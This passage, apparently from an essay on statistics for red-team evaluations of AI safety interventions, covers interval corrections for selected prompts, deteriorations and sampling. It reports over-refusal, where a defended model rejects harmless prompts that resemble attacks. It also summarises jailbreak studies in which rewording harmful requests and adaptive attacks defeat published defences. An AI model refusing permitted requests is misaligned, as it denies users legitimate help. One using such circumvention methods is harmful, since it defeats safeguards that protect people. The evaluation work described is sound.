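With 40 of 200 prompts selected and α at 10%, each interval is at 98%.

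The argument resembles the one for BH. Each interval misses with probability at most $R\alpha/m$, and a miss adds $1/R$ to the share of misses. The $R$ cancels, so each prompt contributes at most $\alpha/m$ on average, and all $m$ prompts together contribute at most $\alpha$.

Suppose one of the 40 prompts drew 15 harmful outputs in 30 runs before the intervention and 6 in 30 after it. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell by 0.30. Under the usual normal approximation, the 90% interval for this fall is 0.11 to 0.49. The corrected 98% interval is 0.03 to 0.57, which is still compatible with almost no improvement.

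### Conditions on the selection rule

The formula requires the results for different prompts to be independent and the selection rule to be fixed in advance. Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that it holds for one-sided intervals under positive regression dependence, the condition BH relies on.

For each prompt, $R$ is the shortest the list could have been if only that prompt's results had been different and it had still been selected. With BH or a fixed threshold, this is the actual length of the list, but under other rules it can be smaller. For example, if the team reports every prompt whose fall is within 0.1 of the largest, one prompt with a very large fall could remove all the others from the list. $R$ may then be as low as 1, which requires intervals at 99.95%.

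A red-teamer who reads transcripts and follows hunches has no fixed rule for selecting prompts. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a procedure that still works in this case, called e-BY, which uses intervals built from e-values. It allows any dependence among the intervals and any selection rule, even one that takes the corrected intervals into account. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* notes that the procedure requires knowing only which prompts were selected, not the rule that selected them. The team can convert ordinary intervals with the formula that turns p-values into e-values, but this makes them much wider. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, a 98% interval of this kind is an ordinary 99.99% interval, and the prompt above would get a range from roughly −0.15 to 0.75.

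The FCR correction widens each interval but doesn't move its centre, which remains too high on average. The intervals at the top of the list still miss more often than those lower down. Teams also have an incentive to select more prompts, as *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) warns, because the intervals get narrower as $R$ grows. A team that selects all 200 prompts can use ordinary 90% intervals.

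### Prompts that got worse

A list of improved prompts can be entirely correct while the model is no safer. Suppose 30 of 200 prompts fall from a harmful rate of 0.5 to 0.1, another 30 rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other 140 stay at 0.5. The average is 0.5 before and after the intervention. With 30 runs per prompt on each version, the team applies BH at 10% once for improvements and once for deteriorations. Typical results follow.

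| Reported as | Really improved | Unchanged | Really worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 26 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Worse | 0 | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Undecided | 4 | 138 | 4 | 146 |

If the team publishes only the first row, readers see 27 improvements with an FDP of 4% and have no reason to suspect that as many prompts got worse. The third row also matters because its 146 prompts include eight real changes that the test missed.

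The team can also do this with a single run of BH on two-sided p-values, which measure evidence of change in either direction. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH then limits the share of false claims even when claims in the wrong direction count as false. *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (2014) gives intervals that show the direction of each selected change.

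In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests that another model had rewritten as attacks. They then tested it with five other attack methods on two sets of requests, which gave ten comparisons. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272. Nine of the ten scores fell, but the score for translated requests from one set rose from 0.040 to 0.115. They call this increase minor, and the new score is low, but a list of only the improvements would have left it out.

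The report also needs a row for harmless requests. The retrained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gives examples in which adding one word associated with attacks made a defended model reject a harmless prompt that the original model still answered.

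### The average over a random sample

The list identifies which prompts improved, while the average change over a random sample of prompts estimates how much the harmful rate changed across the source the team sampled from. The average needs no correction for selection because nobody picks its prompts by their results.

If the 200 prompts in the running example were a random sample from a larger collection, the estimated average fall would be about 0.08, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.11. That is much less impressive than a list of prompts with falls of 0.4 each. To estimate only the average, it would be better to spread the same 12,000 outputs over 6,000 prompts, running each prompt once on each version. This would shrink the margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.02, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between prompts.

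An average can hide harm too. In the example with 30 improvements and 30 deteriorations, the average would be close to zero even if all the deteriorations concerned biological weapons. A report therefore needs both the average and the full three-way list.

Choosing what to sample from is harder. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the attack sets had a similarity score of about 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the user queries. She stresses that the queries came from ordinary use, so the attack sets could still resemble real attacks. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

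### Rewording the prompts

A valid claim about one prompt does not extend to a paraphrase. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests drew a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one of the others.

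More attempts give a model more chances to fail, so the researchers also ran the standard wording five times on two of the models at temperature zero. None of the 370 requests produced a new unsafe answer. The changed wording is therefore the likely cause of the extra failures in those two models, but the researchers did not run this check on the other three. Three of the four rewordings also relied on the same Chinese translation software.

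The average rates hardly changed. Of 20 comparisons between the standard wording and another, only six were significant after correction, and most of those favoured the new wording. Different requests failed in different wordings, and these differences largely cancelled out. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests drew an unsafe answer in the standard wording and 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings.

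Two studies found that rewording had little effect on overall rates, which can stay the same even when results for individual prompts change in both directions. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of whether models put safety ahead of a business goal, found that paraphrasing changed its scores by at most 5 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas about what to protect first and found no reliable shift in four models.

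Deliberate rewording has a much larger effect. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reworded two standard sets of harmful requests so that models would be less likely to refuse them. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on one set and from 10.55% to 79.10% on the other.

A red team can check whether an improvement holds when a prompt is reworded by running several new wordings of each listed prompt on both versions of the model, with the same precautions as when confirming improvements on new prompts.

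### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers who fail with one prompt try another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted their methods to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight defences.

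These results show that a defence's success against old attacks is a poor guide to its success against new ones. A list of improved prompts can still be accurate, since the old attacks may still fail. The defences may also have made new attacks harder, but Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. If an attack that used to take ten attempts now takes ten thousand, the success rate with an unlimited budget will not show the difference. A before-and-after comparison should give the attacker the same budget against both versions and report the attacker's success rate at several levels of effort.

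The results of Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that improvements carry over unevenly to attacks absent from training. Their intervention reduced harm scores by only 28% and 20% on the two sets of requests against a method that reads the model's refusals and rewrites its prompt in response. Against three other methods, the reductions were between 46% and 75%. When they trained the model on prompts from the first method instead, the average reduction across all five methods fell from 43.2% to 28.6%. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) also found that training against a single attack transferred poorly to others, while training against a mixture transferred well. Results for attacks that the developer did not train on are therefore more informative than results for a longer list of attacks that it did.

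### What safe outputs show about rare harms

After an intervention, a developer may also report that the model produced no harmful outputs on an entire test set. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the harm would otherwise be. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget.

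Suppose the harmful rate is either 0.001 or half that, and 520 prompts all draw safe outputs. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The table shows how quickly this evidence weakens as harm becomes rarer.

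| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 safe outputs | Safe outputs needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.0001 and 0.00005 | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The first row gives Kaur's argument against dismissing safety benchmarks. At a rate of 0.01, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing none is strong evidence for a lower rate. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate, though less strongly. For rarer harms, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. At a rate of 0.001, one harmful output shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54.

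A test that finds no harmful outputs also puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%. The same calculation for one prompt with 30 safe outputs gives a limit of 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the prompt ten times would probably succeed at least once.

Kaur assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. A stricter judge counts more outputs as harmful, which raises the measured rate and can make a rare harm common enough to measure. Near-duplicate prompts weaken a clean result because they count as fewer independent trials. The limits also apply only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Without an assumption linking that source to real use, a clean result gives no upper limit on the rate of harm after release.

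Kaur's calculation also covers adaptive attacks, but it counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for unsafe over safe, far stronger evidence than 520 safe outputs give about a rate of 0.001. If it would succeed 85% of the time even against the safe model, the ratio is only 0.67. Developers therefore have to measure how often their red team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and at least put an upper limit on how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models suitable for the first measurement but almost never publish the result.
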